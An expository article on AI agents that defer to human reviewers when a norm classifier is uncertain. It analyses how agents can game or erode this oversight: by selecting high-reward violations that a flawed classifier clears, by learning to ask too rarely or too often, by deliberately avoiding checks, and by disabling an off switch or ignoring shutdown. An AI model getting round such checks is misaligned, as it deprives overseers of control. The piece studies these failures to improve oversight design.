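# How acting agents can game or wear down deferral to humans when a norm classifier is uncertain

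## How an agent with a norm classifier decides when to ask a human

Deferral under uncertainty is a safety arrangement for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as deleting files, sending messages or making moves in a game, as well as by producing text. Before each action, the agent runs a norm classifier, a learned model that scores a description of the action for how likely it is to break a social or moral norm, or a rule on what the agent may do. A deferral rule then uses the score and its uncertainty to decide whether the agent acts, refuses, or asks a human reviewer and waits. People review only the doubtful cases, which saves reviewers' time and matters when one person oversees many agents.

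Suppose a user tells an office agent to free up space on a team's shared drive. The agent finds a large folder of photographs that nobody has opened for two years, and it sends the classifier a short description of its proposal to delete the folder. Clearing out unused files is ordinary tidying, but destroying a colleague's photographs without telling them may not be acceptable. The classifier's training examples support both judgments, so its score is uncertain. The agent leaves the folder in place and asks the user whether to delete it.

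*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language-model agents, finds that most production systems pause at certain points to let a person approve or reject an action. It lists low confidence among the usual triggers, along with irreversible operations and sensitive data. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) names Microsoft Agent Framework as a product that supports escalation when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. With a norm classifier, the uncertainty is specifically about whether people would accept the action, so the decision to ask depends on what the classifier has learned about people's judgments.

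### What the classifier learns from

Much of this work goes back to ETHICS, a dataset that *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced. It holds over 130,000 examples on justice, well-being, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a model reads an account of what someone did and predicts whether people would judge it wrong. To keep the cases clear-cut, the dataset excludes scenarios with low agreement and includes Reddit posts only where at least 95 percent of voters agreed. RoBERTa-large, a language model of the time, got 90.4 percent of the ordinary commonsense test right and 63.4 percent of a harder one, on which random guessing would score about 50 percent.

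*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presented Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. Its developers compiled these from existing datasets, including the commonsense part of ETHICS, and kept the crowdworkers' labels unchanged.

### Jiminy Cricket: a classifier that steers an agent

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) connected a RoBERTa classifier trained on ETHICS to an agent that plays text adventures, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. They used 25 games by Infocom. Annotators went through more than 400,000 lines of source code and rated the severity of morally significant events from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. By these annotations, 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points in expert walkthroughs were immoral, so the games' scoring is a poor moral guide.

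At each turn a language model proposes candidate commands, and a second network estimates how much game reward each command *a* will bring in the current context *c*. This estimate is the command's value, Q(c, a). The classifier then reads a sentence built from the command alone: the word "I", the command, and a full stop. It returns an immorality score f(a), and the agent corrects the value:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

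The bracketed term equals 1 if the score exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so only commands above the threshold lose γ from their value. Hendrycks and colleagues set γ to 10. Since the agent picks commands with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, a loss of 10 divides a command's odds by about 22,000, which effectively bans it. The context c enters Q but not f, so taking a lamp gets the same score whether the lamp lies in a ditch or stands on somebody's desk.

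They set the threshold at 0.39, the point at which the classifier flagged 10 percent of the acceptable commands in a trial on the games. That 10 percent is a false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable actions that a check stops or, where the agent can ask, sends to a human. The miss rate is the share of violations that the check lets through. A violation is any action that the people the agent serves would judge impermissible if they understood it fully. Raising the threshold lowers false alarms and adds misses. How many misses come with a given false-alarm rate depends on the classifier, and this one was mediocre. In the same trial, a randomly chosen immoral command scored higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one 72.5 percent of the time, a measure known as AUROC. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

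These averages come from the paper's tables. Immorality is the total severity of harm to others in one episode, and completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent won.

| Agent | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier with threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Classifier, raw score as penalty | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Perfect classifier | 0.13 | 3.52% |

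By these figures, the classifier cut immorality by 39 percent with almost no loss of points, and a perfect classifier, which read the annotations directly, cut it by 96 percent. The paper's text gives a 64 percent reduction, with improvement in 23 of the 25 games, but its per-game table shows improvement in 22. The 64 percent figure may come from dividing the difference between the two immorality averages by the lower one instead of the higher one, which gives just under 65. The underlying player was the same in both runs, so most of the difference between 39 and 96 percent comes from the classifier's mistakes. All the players were weak, each winning less than 4 percent of the points on average.

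This agent never asks a human. It also discards the information it would need to decide when to ask, because it treats a score of 0.40 the same as 0.99, and 0.38 the same as 0.01. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the raw score would keep that information, but the table shows that this did worse than the threshold on both counts, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to noise in the scores. Scores too noisy to use as a penalty can still help identify which commands to ask about, and a human's answer would have been most useful for commands scoring just above or below 0.39.

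*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) continues this approach but does not have the agent ask a human. It steers game-playing agents with separate classifiers for killing, deception, stealing and other attributes, using MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games. The classifiers averaged 88.8 percent accuracy and caught 89.6 percent of the cases they should have caught. The agent blends the probabilities from its reward-seeking policy with those from the classifiers, using a weight α that the operator picks. At α = 0.5, ethical violations fell from 162 to 100 on a scale where a random player scores 100, and the agent's points fell from 29.7 to 15.6. With the classifiers in full control, the agent scored 94.7 for violations and earned 11.9 points, about what the random player earns. Part of this loss of points may be avoidable, because an agent that could ask a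 human would not have to give up a high-scoring action merely because it looked suspect.

### The deferral rule

To ask sensibly the agent needs a score and also a measure of how far to trust it. A common way to get both is an ensemble, a handful of classifiers that engineers train separately for the same job. The mean of their scores serves as the estimate, and the spread of the scores (here their standard deviation) measures ensemble disagreement. A simple deferral rule then reads as follows:

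- If the spread exceeds a limit, ask.
- If the spread is within the limit and the mean is low, act.
- If the spread is within the limit and the mean is high, refuse.
- If the spread is within the limit and the mean falls in between, ask.

Suppose the office agent has five classifiers, a spread limit of 0.15, and cut-offs for the mean at 0.3 and 0.8. For the photo folder, the classifiers return 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.10. The mean is 0.25 and the spread, measured as the population standard deviation, is about 0.21. On the mean alone, the agent would delete the folder, and a threshold of 0.39 like the one in Jiminy Cricket would also have allowed the deletion. The agent asks the user first because the spread is above the limit. If the user had asked the agent to empty its own temporary files, the five scores might all have been near 0.05, with a spread close to zero, and the agent would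 have gone ahead.

The cut-offs in this example are arbitrary. Under the framing in *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of how language models choose between acting and handing over, the agent should hand over when the expected loss from a wrong action exceeds the value of the person's time. If a wrongful deletion is fifty times as bad as a query, the agent should ask once the chance of a mistake exceeds 2 percent, so a cut-off of 0.3 is far too lax. The calculation also requires the score to be a calibrated probability, which it often is not.

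*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a guard that has the same three outcomes but gets its uncertainty from a single small language model, fine-tuned to review each step of an office agent's work. The guard reads the user's task, any stored notes on the user's preferences, the steps so far and the proposed action, then assigns probabilities to executing, asking and refusing. If refusing is the most probable, the guard refuses. Otherwise it divides the probability of executing by the combined probability of executing and asking, and lets the action run only if the result reaches a threshold (0.68 in the main test). With probabilities of 0.50 for executing, 0.40 for asking and 0.10 for refusing, the ratio is 0.56, so the guard asks even though executing was the most probable outcome.

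On 1,436 test steps, the guard referred to a human 5.05 percent of the actions it should have run, and ran 4.96 percent of those it should have asked about. The first figure is the false-alarm rate for queries. The second is similar to a miss rate, but some actions that call for a question are not violations. GPT-5.5, a large commercial model working from instructions alone, had rates of 8.33 and 27.46 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the guard, a small model trained on labels from the same process that produced the test labels. On an email service that Chen and colleagues had kept out of training, the guard wrongly referred 16.49 percent of harmless actions and wrongly ran 7.69 percent of those that needed a question. Its overall accuracy there was still higher than the best commercial model's, at 85 percent compared with 81.

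### Missing data and real disagreement

A norm classifier's score can be uncertain for two different reasons. One is lack of data. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's research agenda on agents that ask for help, describes a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered counters and now has a vase in its way. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, but more examples or an answer from a person would. Plaut also reports a proof that, under certain conditions, an agent can come to perform nearly as well as its human mentor while the rate of its queries falls toward zero. The conditions are demanding, since the agent must measure exactly how far each new situation is from the ones it knows. Still, the proof illustrates why asking is attractive when data are lacking, since each answer reduces what the agent still needs to ask.

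The other cause of uncertainty is that people disagree about the norm. Some would mind if a colleague cleared out their unused files, and some would not. If people are evenly split, more examples will make the estimate of that split more precise but won't resolve the disagreement. A reviewer can decide what the agent does with this folder, but another reviewer might reasonably have decided otherwise.

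In principle, an ensemble can distinguish missing data from divided data. Separately trained classifiers fill gaps in the data in different ways, so their scores scatter, as they did for the photographs. If the data are plentiful but divided, all five classifiers should learn the division and score near 0.5, with hardly any spread. The rule above sends both cases to a human, but more examples should reduce only the scatter.

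A classifier's uncertainty can be a weak guide to human disagreement. A model can learn that a question divides people only if its training data include such questions, and the ETHICS dataset deliberately excludes them. Mujtaba and colleagues likewise discarded records on which annotators had reached no consensus. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* reports a direct test on about 1,000 contentious cases, in which the models' uncertainty identified human disagreement with an AUROC of only 56 to 69 percent. That is closer to guesswork than to a usable signal, so an agent with such a classifier may not hesitate over questions that divide people.

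The spread can also be an unreliable signal of when to ask. Plaut describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to fetch a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the wall. They then let the agent ask a mentor for help, but asking when an ensemble signaled trouble worked no better than asking at random. The result carries over only loosely to norms, because finding a moved coin is not a moral question, but the worry is likely the same. Classifiers that learned from the same examples can share the same errors, and then the spread stays small.

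Some disagreement arises because the classifier lacks information about whose judgment counts. Chen and colleagues tested this with pairs of identical actions, where one action in each pair came with a note on the user's preferences that changed the right answer. For example, a cautious user might want to be asked before a routine edit, while a permissive user might have approved such edits in advance. Their guard scored 88.4 percent without the notes and 87.0 percent with them. Claude Opus 4.7, again working from instructions alone, fell from 72.5 to 56.5 percent. The notes stated the relevant preference outright, which real users seldom do.

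### Where the scheme can fail

The office agent's deferral can fail at four points. First, the classifiers may all score the deletion near 0.05 even though the owner of the photographs would be appalled, so they are confidently wrong and the agent sends no query. Second, the description may omit a detail that would have raised doubt, such as who owns the photographs. Third, the agent may send so many queries that the user stops reading them carefully (approval fatigue). Fourth, even a rested user with only one query to answer may approve the deletion because the agent proposed it (automation bias).

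## What makes an agent ask too rarely or too often

An agent games a deferral rule when its way of choosing actions, or the training behind it, favors actions that get past the rule over actions that people would accept. It also games the rule when something pushes it to ask more or less often than the risk justifies. Harmful actions can repeatedly get past the rule without gaming, since even an agent that picked actions at random would run into the classifier's mistakes.

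### Selection, habit and avoidance

Three mechanisms can do this, and they look alike to an outside observer. The simplest is selection, which involves no learning. Suppose the office agent drafts thirty ways to free up space, drops those that the classifier flags, and carries out the one that frees the most. Destructive proposals tend to free a lot of space, so any that the classifier wrongly cleared are likely to rank near the top. As a result, violations make up a larger share of the chosen actions than of all cleared actions.

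An agent's habit of asking too rarely or too often comes from training. If developers reward finished tasks and count each question as a delay, the agent learns to ask less, even where it should ask. If they penalize unapproved violations but don't penalize questions, it learns to ask about everything. The agent can learn either habit without having any model of the check.

In deliberate avoidance, the agent uses information about the check to choose an action because the check won't stop it. Selection and habit don't require intention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) takes a similar distinction from the International AI Safety Report. In active loss of control, an agent intentionally subverts human command. Passive loss of control is unintentional, and can happen because people trust the agent too much or because its decisions become too many or too complex to oversee. Deliberate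 avoidance fits the active category.

A low rate of asking fits all three mechanisms, and it also fits a classifier that is simply wrong. Experiments can separate them:

- For selection, freeze the agent and vary the number of candidate actions. If selection is at work, violations should rise with the number of candidates and fall back when the agent picks at random among the cleared ones.
- For habit, compare copies of the agent that had different training rewards. A habit follows the reward used in training and changes little when the stakes of the current task change.
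- For avoidance, tell the agent about a check that its training never included, and compare its behavior with and without that check. Selection and habit don't easily explain a shift that fits the new check.

The test for avoidance is the least conclusive, because an agent may have learned a general habit of reacting to any mention of monitoring. Most failures of deferral require only selection or habit, and ordinary planning and training produce both.

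### When a question is worth its cost

To say that an agent asks too rarely, one needs a standard, and the cost rule, which earlier gave a 2 percent cut-off for deletions, supplies one. Let p be the chance that an action is a violation, c_ask the cost of a query and c_wrong the cost of a violation. Acting loses p · c_wrong on average, so asking a reviewer who never errs is cheaper when

p > c_ask / c_wrong

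If a query carries a penalty of 1 and a violation a penalty of 20, the agent should ask whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 5 percent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this is the only threshold that minimizes the expected penalty when the agent's estimates are calibrated, and that a constant bias in the estimates raises that penalty. An agent that underestimates every risk by 3 percentage points will act on risks of up to 8 percent. At 8 percent, the expected penalty is 1.6 for acting and 1 for asking.

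Real reviewers miss things. If the reviewer catches only a fraction q of violations, asking costs c_ask plus the loss from those that slip through, p · (1 − q) · c_wrong. Setting this against the loss from acting gives a new threshold:

p > c_ask / (q · c_wrong)

If q is 0.136, the catch rate used later in the discussion of overloaded reviewers, the threshold rises from 5 percent to about 37 percent. If q is below 0.05, the threshold exceeds 100 percent and asking is never worthwhile. At a 30 percent risk, a reviewer with a 37 percent threshold stops too few violations to justify a query, but that doesn't make the risk tolerable.

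The formula assumes that wrong refusals cause no loss, and it compares asking only with acting. Under that assumption, an agent that can refuse on its own could avoid all losses by refusing everything. Suppose instead that blocking an acceptable action carries a loss of 5, and that the reviewer never blocks one. With a perfect reviewer, the agent should act when the chance of a violation is below 5 percent, ask between 5 and 80 percent, and refuse above 80. With a reviewer who catches only 13.6 percent of violations, it should act up to 20 percent and refuse above that. Asking is never the best choice with this reviewer, because even at 20 percent its expected loss is about 4.5, compared with 4 for acting or refusing.

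### The off-switch game

The cost rule is a designer's calculation. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an agent that already aims at a person's benefit would choose to ask. In the game, a robot is considering an action that affects a human, and only the human knows the action's value to them, U. The robot can act at once and produce U, switch itself off and produce 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

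Suppose deleting the photo folder is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. A rational human would stop only the bad deletion, so waiting is worth 0.9. The incentive to wait is therefore 0.5, the chance of a violation times its cost, as in the cost rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, this incentive is never negative with a rational human and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

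An unreliable human weakens the incentive. If the human in this example gives the right answer only 60 percent of the time, waiting is worth 0.34 and the robot does better to act. The break-even point is about 64 percent. The paper's own model has a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

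Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices track value closely. The second is large when the robot expects a clear gain or loss and the human often overrules it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

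The robot in this game faces no penalty for asking. In the photo example, a penalty above 0.5 per question would make it act without asking, even with a perfect reviewer. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the wider framework behind the game, varies the assumptions that there is a single round, that the human is rational and that feedback carries no penalty. Minor changes to these assumptions can produce an agent that no longer defers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

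### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. In the office example, only the agent has opened the folder, but the user may know whose photographs are in it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this kind of situation with a file-deletion example. The human knows whether the computer runs the old or new version of an operating system, and the assistant knows which version its deletion code suits. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

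| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, because the human then refuses on version 1.0 and avoids the crash worth −5. So under the best policy the assistant doesn't ask half the time, even though the human is rational and both have the same goal.

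Giving the human more information can make an assistant defer less. In a second example, Garber and colleagues let the human see the full version number instead of only its first digit. The assistant goes from always asking to asking about only one of two kinds of code, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. They also show that an assistant able to pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss, but that a message channel too narrow to carry all of it can reduce deferral. This is a reason to design queries that report what the agent has seen rather than merely request permission.

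### Is the agent actually uncertain?

All these incentives to ask depend on the agent's uncertainty about what people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates that the agent must have calibrated uncertainty about its objective and must treat human interventions as reasonably rational signals of that objective. If either condition weakens, the agent has less reason to defer.

An agent with a norm classifier may have no reason to value a human's answer, because its planner usually pursues a task reward and the deferral rule is imposed from outside. The rule also relies on a trained model's uncertainty, and that model can be confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates the harm such an error can do with a game in which the robot has a faulty reward model in 5 percent of cases and ignores an instruction to shut down in those cases. Each such case brings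 a loss of 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The best possible outcome is worth only 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper*, Carey's alternative is to favor systems that obey shutdown under weaker assumptions, such as one small verified module working correctly, over systems that need an entire prior or reward function to be right. The equivalent for the office agent would be a fixed rule to ask before any permanent deletion, whatever the classifier's score. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead makes deference a separate objective that outranks the task reward, and proves that the agent defers in the single-round, partially observable game. Deference then no longer depends on the agent's doubt about its goals, but ranking it highly doesn't determine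 which of a thousand routine actions the agent should ask about.

Current language models are often poorly calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often the models handed decisions over, then compared those estimates with the models' actual accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 percent).

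### Thresholds differ from model to model

The same study measured the threshold at which eight models from four families switch between acting and handing over to a human. The models predicted recorded human decisions in demand forecasting, loan approval, content moderation and film recommendation, and a fifth set of driving dilemmas served as a side test. After each prediction, the model chose whether to implement it or pass the case to a human. In the main condition, the prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was for that kind of case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half the time.

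This implicit threshold was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. In the Qwen3.5 family, the small model had the lower threshold, at 56 percent compared with 81 percent for the large one. For two models the estimate exceeded 100 percent, meaning the fitted line stayed above a half even at perfect accuracy. Neither size, architecture nor confidence predicted the threshold. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, had the highest average estimate of its own accuracy, 97 percent, but also one of the most cautious thresholds.

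DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as handing over the decision, so the models should have acted only when their chance of being right was above 75 percent. The table gives the share of decisions that followed this rule.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
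| Stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation raised its score to between 98 and 100 percent, including on film recommendations, which were not in its training data. But the prompt still stated the accuracy, so the model only had to read that number and multiply. When the prompt left it out, the model generated its own figure, and its score fell to about 84 percent overall and to between 48 and 68 percent at the 4-to-1 cost ratio. Fine-tuning had taught it to apply the cost rule but not to estimate how likely it was to be wrong. A norm classifier could in principle supply that estimate if its scores were calibrated.

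The six models tested handed over between 68 and 100 percent of the driving dilemmas, which are the cases closest to norms, and the stated accuracy made little difference. This is encouraging for cases that look like moral dilemmas, but it is weaker evidence about the photo folder, which looks like tidying.

### What training rewards teach

The best evidence for habit comes from experiments that change the reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) first tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medicine and science questions. The prompts stated a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer and allowed the model to abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time and got more than 10 percent of answers wrong.

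A training method called Reinforced Hesitation gives a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it gains by answering only if p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50 percent at λ = 1 and about 91 percent at λ = 10. On logic puzzles, a small model trained with λ = 0 almost never abstained and got about 15 percent wrong. With λ = 1, it abstained on roughly 60 percent of the hard puzzles and 10 percent of the easy ones, and errors fell below 2 percent. With λ = 20, it abstained on everything.

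The same trade-off was milder in competition mathematics. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent, while abstentions rose from near zero to 34 percent. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on a mixture of penalties and stated the current penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. The test for habit is designed to detect this pattern, in which behavior depends far more on the training reward than on the penalty stated in the prompt. However, these experiments cover only half of deferral, because nobody answers the questions that the model declines.

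### Agents that could ask but don't

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for information they need. It uses 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary pieces of information removed, made vague or contradicted. The agent can get this information by asking a simulated human, a language model that answers only when a question targets one of the gaps. Most gaps become visible only after the agent has started work.

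*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same company, Scale, reports that agents solved 80 to 90 percent of tasks overall with full information and about 30 percent when they had to ask for what was missing. It counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The original paper reports lower rates, 75 to 89 percent with full information and 4 to 24 percent when agents had to ask. The drop also depends on the kind of task. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 90.7 to 39.3 percent on databases and from 69.1 to 9.4 percent on software. GPT-5.4 found only 23 percent of the information gaps in the database tasks and 27 percent in the software tasks.

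Only some of these failures happen because the agent doesn't notice the gap. In 45 percent of the Claude failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, the agent recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Recognizing uncertainty doesn't help a deferral rule unless it leads the agent to ask. Nothing in these results suggests that the agents deliberately avoided the simulated human, since they had nothing to gain by doing so and failed the task as a result of not asking.

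Instructions can change how readily an agent asks, though the effect varies between agents. In *HiL-Dynamics*, tuned instructions and a custom tool for asking raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7 to 53 percent, but that of Claude Code only from 3 to 15 percent. Codex improved most when explicitly ordered to ask, and Claude Code when forbidden to infer the missing information from existing code. So a direct instruction can work where a stated penalty doesn't, but developers need to test it on each agent.

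### Putting a price on questions

If queries carry no penalty, the cost rule's threshold falls to zero and any risk justifies a question. An agent penalized only for unapproved violations will then ask constantly, because asking protects its score and the reviewer does the extra work. If the agent is instead penalized for the delay each query causes, while most violations go unpenalized, it will score higher by not asking.

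Overman and Bayati have the agent choose at each step whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. Both share one reward, which subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action and small ones for a question and for oversight. In a grid world with lava, where these penalties were 50, 0.1 and 0.1, the violation rate fell from about 15 percent to zero during training. The agent's rate of asking and the human's rate of overseeing both fell from around 50 percent to 28 percent. A second test used 144 office-style scenarios built so that always asking and never asking both score poorly, but language models played both the agent and the human. The design also needs a list of unsafe actions for every situation. If the list omits a violation, the agent gets a higher reward for not asking about it.

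HiL-Bench discourages indiscriminate questions through its score, Ask-F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Precision (P) is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall (R) is the share of gaps that the agent resolves. An agent that resolves four of five gaps with fifty questions has 80 percent recall but 8 percent precision, so it scores 14.5 percent. If it resolved the same four gaps with five questions, it would score 80 percent. The formula leaves a loophole by counting repeated questions as relevant, so they don't lower precision.

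The score also doesn't measure what is at stake. If each gap stood for a violation with a loss of 20 and each question carried a loss of 1, the fifty questions would add a loss of 50 and prevent a loss of 80. Under the cost rule, asking them would be better than staying silent, as long as the reviewer stayed attentive.

For training, Trinh and colleagues used a simpler reward that gave +0.3 for a question that found a gap, −0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated a resolved point, and a final bonus equal to the share of gaps found. Without the bonus, asking raises the expected reward when the question has more than a 25 percent chance of finding a gap. With the bonus and an average of 3.8 gaps per task, that threshold falls to about 15 percent. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way improved in both precision and recall on held-out tasks. Training on databases also improved its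 questions about software, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about when to ask.

Rewarding well-targeted questions is therefore a promising remedy for both silence and over-asking, but it will be harder to apply to norms. HiL-Bench can score each question because its makers know where they hid the gaps, and no such list exists for the ways an action might offend someone. Scoring questions by the reviewer's answer instead would introduce a bias. At a threshold of 5 percent, the agent should ask about an action with a 6 percent risk, even though the reviewer should approve it 94 times in 100. A reward that treated those approvals as wasted questions would train the agent to stop asking in these cases. Recall is even harder to measure, because someone has to inspect a random sample of the actions that the agent took without asking, which takes some of the time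 that deferral saves.

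## Violations the classifier clears with confidence

An agent that follows its deferral rule exactly will still carry out some violations, because the rule applies only when the classifier's scores show uncertainty. In a confident error, the classifier scores a violation as acceptable with low uncertainty, so the agent does not query a human.

### What counts as a confident error

Most classifier errors are less dangerous than confidently clearing a violation. When the five classifiers first scored the deletion of the photo folder, their mean was too low for a violation, but their scores varied enough to trigger a query, so the user could correct the mistake. If a classifier is confident that a harmless action is a violation, the agent refuses, which is inconvenient but leaves the photos in place. Accuracy figures combine all these errors, as does the gap between the learned and the perfect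 classifier in Jiminy Cricket.

Confident error also differs from unfamiliarity, which is an action's distance from the training examples. An unfamiliar action may get an uncertain score, which triggers deferral, or a confident score that happens to be right. Classifiers can also make confident errors about familiar actions. Suppose annotators kept marking "I deleted old files from the shared drive" as acceptable because nothing prompted them to wonder whose files they were. More examples labeled this way would only make the classifiers more confident in the wrong answer, and a check that flags unfamiliar actions wouldn't catch the error.

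In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues use the similar phrase "confident failure" for an agent that never asks and submits plausible but wrong work, whether or not it noticed a gap. A confident error arises earlier, in the classifier, so an agent that asked about every doubt would still make it.

### Why disagreement misses shared error

Let t be the score that an action deserves, meaning the score that fully informed people would give it. Classifier i in the ensemble returns

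s_i = t + b + e_i

where b is the error that all the classifiers share on this action and e_i is the error peculiar to classifier i. The ensemble's mean is t + b plus the average of the individual errors. Subtracting this mean from any one score removes both t and b, so the spread depends only on the individual errors.

Suppose the deletion of the photo folder deserves 0.85, the shared error is −0.80, and the individual errors are 0, −0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0. The classifiers return 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05. These scores have a spread of about 0.006, far below the office agent's limit of 0.15. An action that deserved 0.05 would get the same five scores with no shared error. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the scores from an ensemble of AI evaluators can't, on their own, reveal a shared error. Finding it takes further assumptions or an outside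 measure of quality, such as a human label.

They also show how the two kinds of error behave across many cases. If shared and individual errors are independent and average zero, then for J classifiers

Variance of the mean's error = Var(b) + Var(e) / J

Expected squared spread = Var(e) · (J − 1) / J

Suppose shared errors have a standard deviation of 0.20 and individual errors one of 0.05. Five classifiers will typically have a spread of about 0.045 and a mean that is off by 0.20. With the two standard deviations swapped, the typical spread rises to 0.18 and the typical error of the mean falls to 0.10. The second ensemble disagrees four times as much but is about twice as accurate, so a rule that defers to humans when the spread exceeds 0.15 would send them mostly queries from the more accurate ensemble.

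### How choosing for reward concentrates errors

Designers might respond by penalizing disagreement, so that the agent ranks actions by reward minus a multiple of the spread in the classifiers' scores. This lowers the rank of destructive actions that the classifiers disagree about. But a shared error adds nothing to the spread, so a destructive action that they all misjudge in the same way keeps its full reward, however large the multiple, and the agent can still choose it.

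Even a few violations that the classifier clears can matter. Suppose the office agent considers 1,000 candidate actions over a month, 50 of which are violations. The classifier clears 855, including 5 violations, and the agent carries out the 20 cleared actions with the highest reward. If those include 4 of the 5 violations, 20% of those 20 actions are violations, compared with about 0.6% of all cleared actions.

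| Group of actions | Number | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Cleared by the classifier | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Carried out | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The classifier misses 10 percent of violations, whichever action the agent then chooses. A developer who checked a random sample of cleared candidates would estimate an error rate of about 0.6 percent. The selection effect makes the rate 34 times as high among the actions the agent takes, which are the only ones that affect anyone.

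The size of this effect depends on how strongly violations correlate with reward. If reward were unrelated to whether an action was acceptable, the top 20 would contain 0.12 violations on average, and selection would do no extra harm. The figure of 4 is an assumption, but violations and reward are probably correlated in many tasks, as they were in the Jiminy Cricket games, where immoral actions often earned points.

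More search makes the problem worse, though slowly. Afrin and Shihab analyze a system that draws K candidates and keeps the one its evaluators score highest on average. Under their assumptions, the average score overstates the winner's quality by at most a constant plus √(2σ² ln K) in expectation, where σ² limits how widely the evaluators' average error varies. Going from 20 candidates to 1,000 raises the second term by about 52 percent. Their system searches for a high evaluator score, whereas the office agent searches for reward and needs only a passing score, so the formula indicates the trend but doesn't predict a norm classifier's error rate.

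### High confidence far from the data

Searching for reward can also lead an agent to actions unlike any in the classifier's training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence is a poor guide for such inputs in a large class of neural networks. The result covers networks of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

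An input that moves outward from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays in it. From then on, the gap between the class scores grows in proportion to the distance. The network's last step, a softmax function, converts a large gap into near certainty. With two classes and a gap that starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per step, the network is 62 percent confident after one step, 99.3 percent after ten and 99.995 percent after twenty.

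For almost any input x, the probability that the network gives to some class at the input αx tends to 1 as the factor α grows. The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same linear part in any region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak. They add that an option to reject uncertain inputs won't help, because the classifier's output for these scaled inputs doesn't look uncertain. A deferral rule that relies on the classifier's own confidence is such an option.

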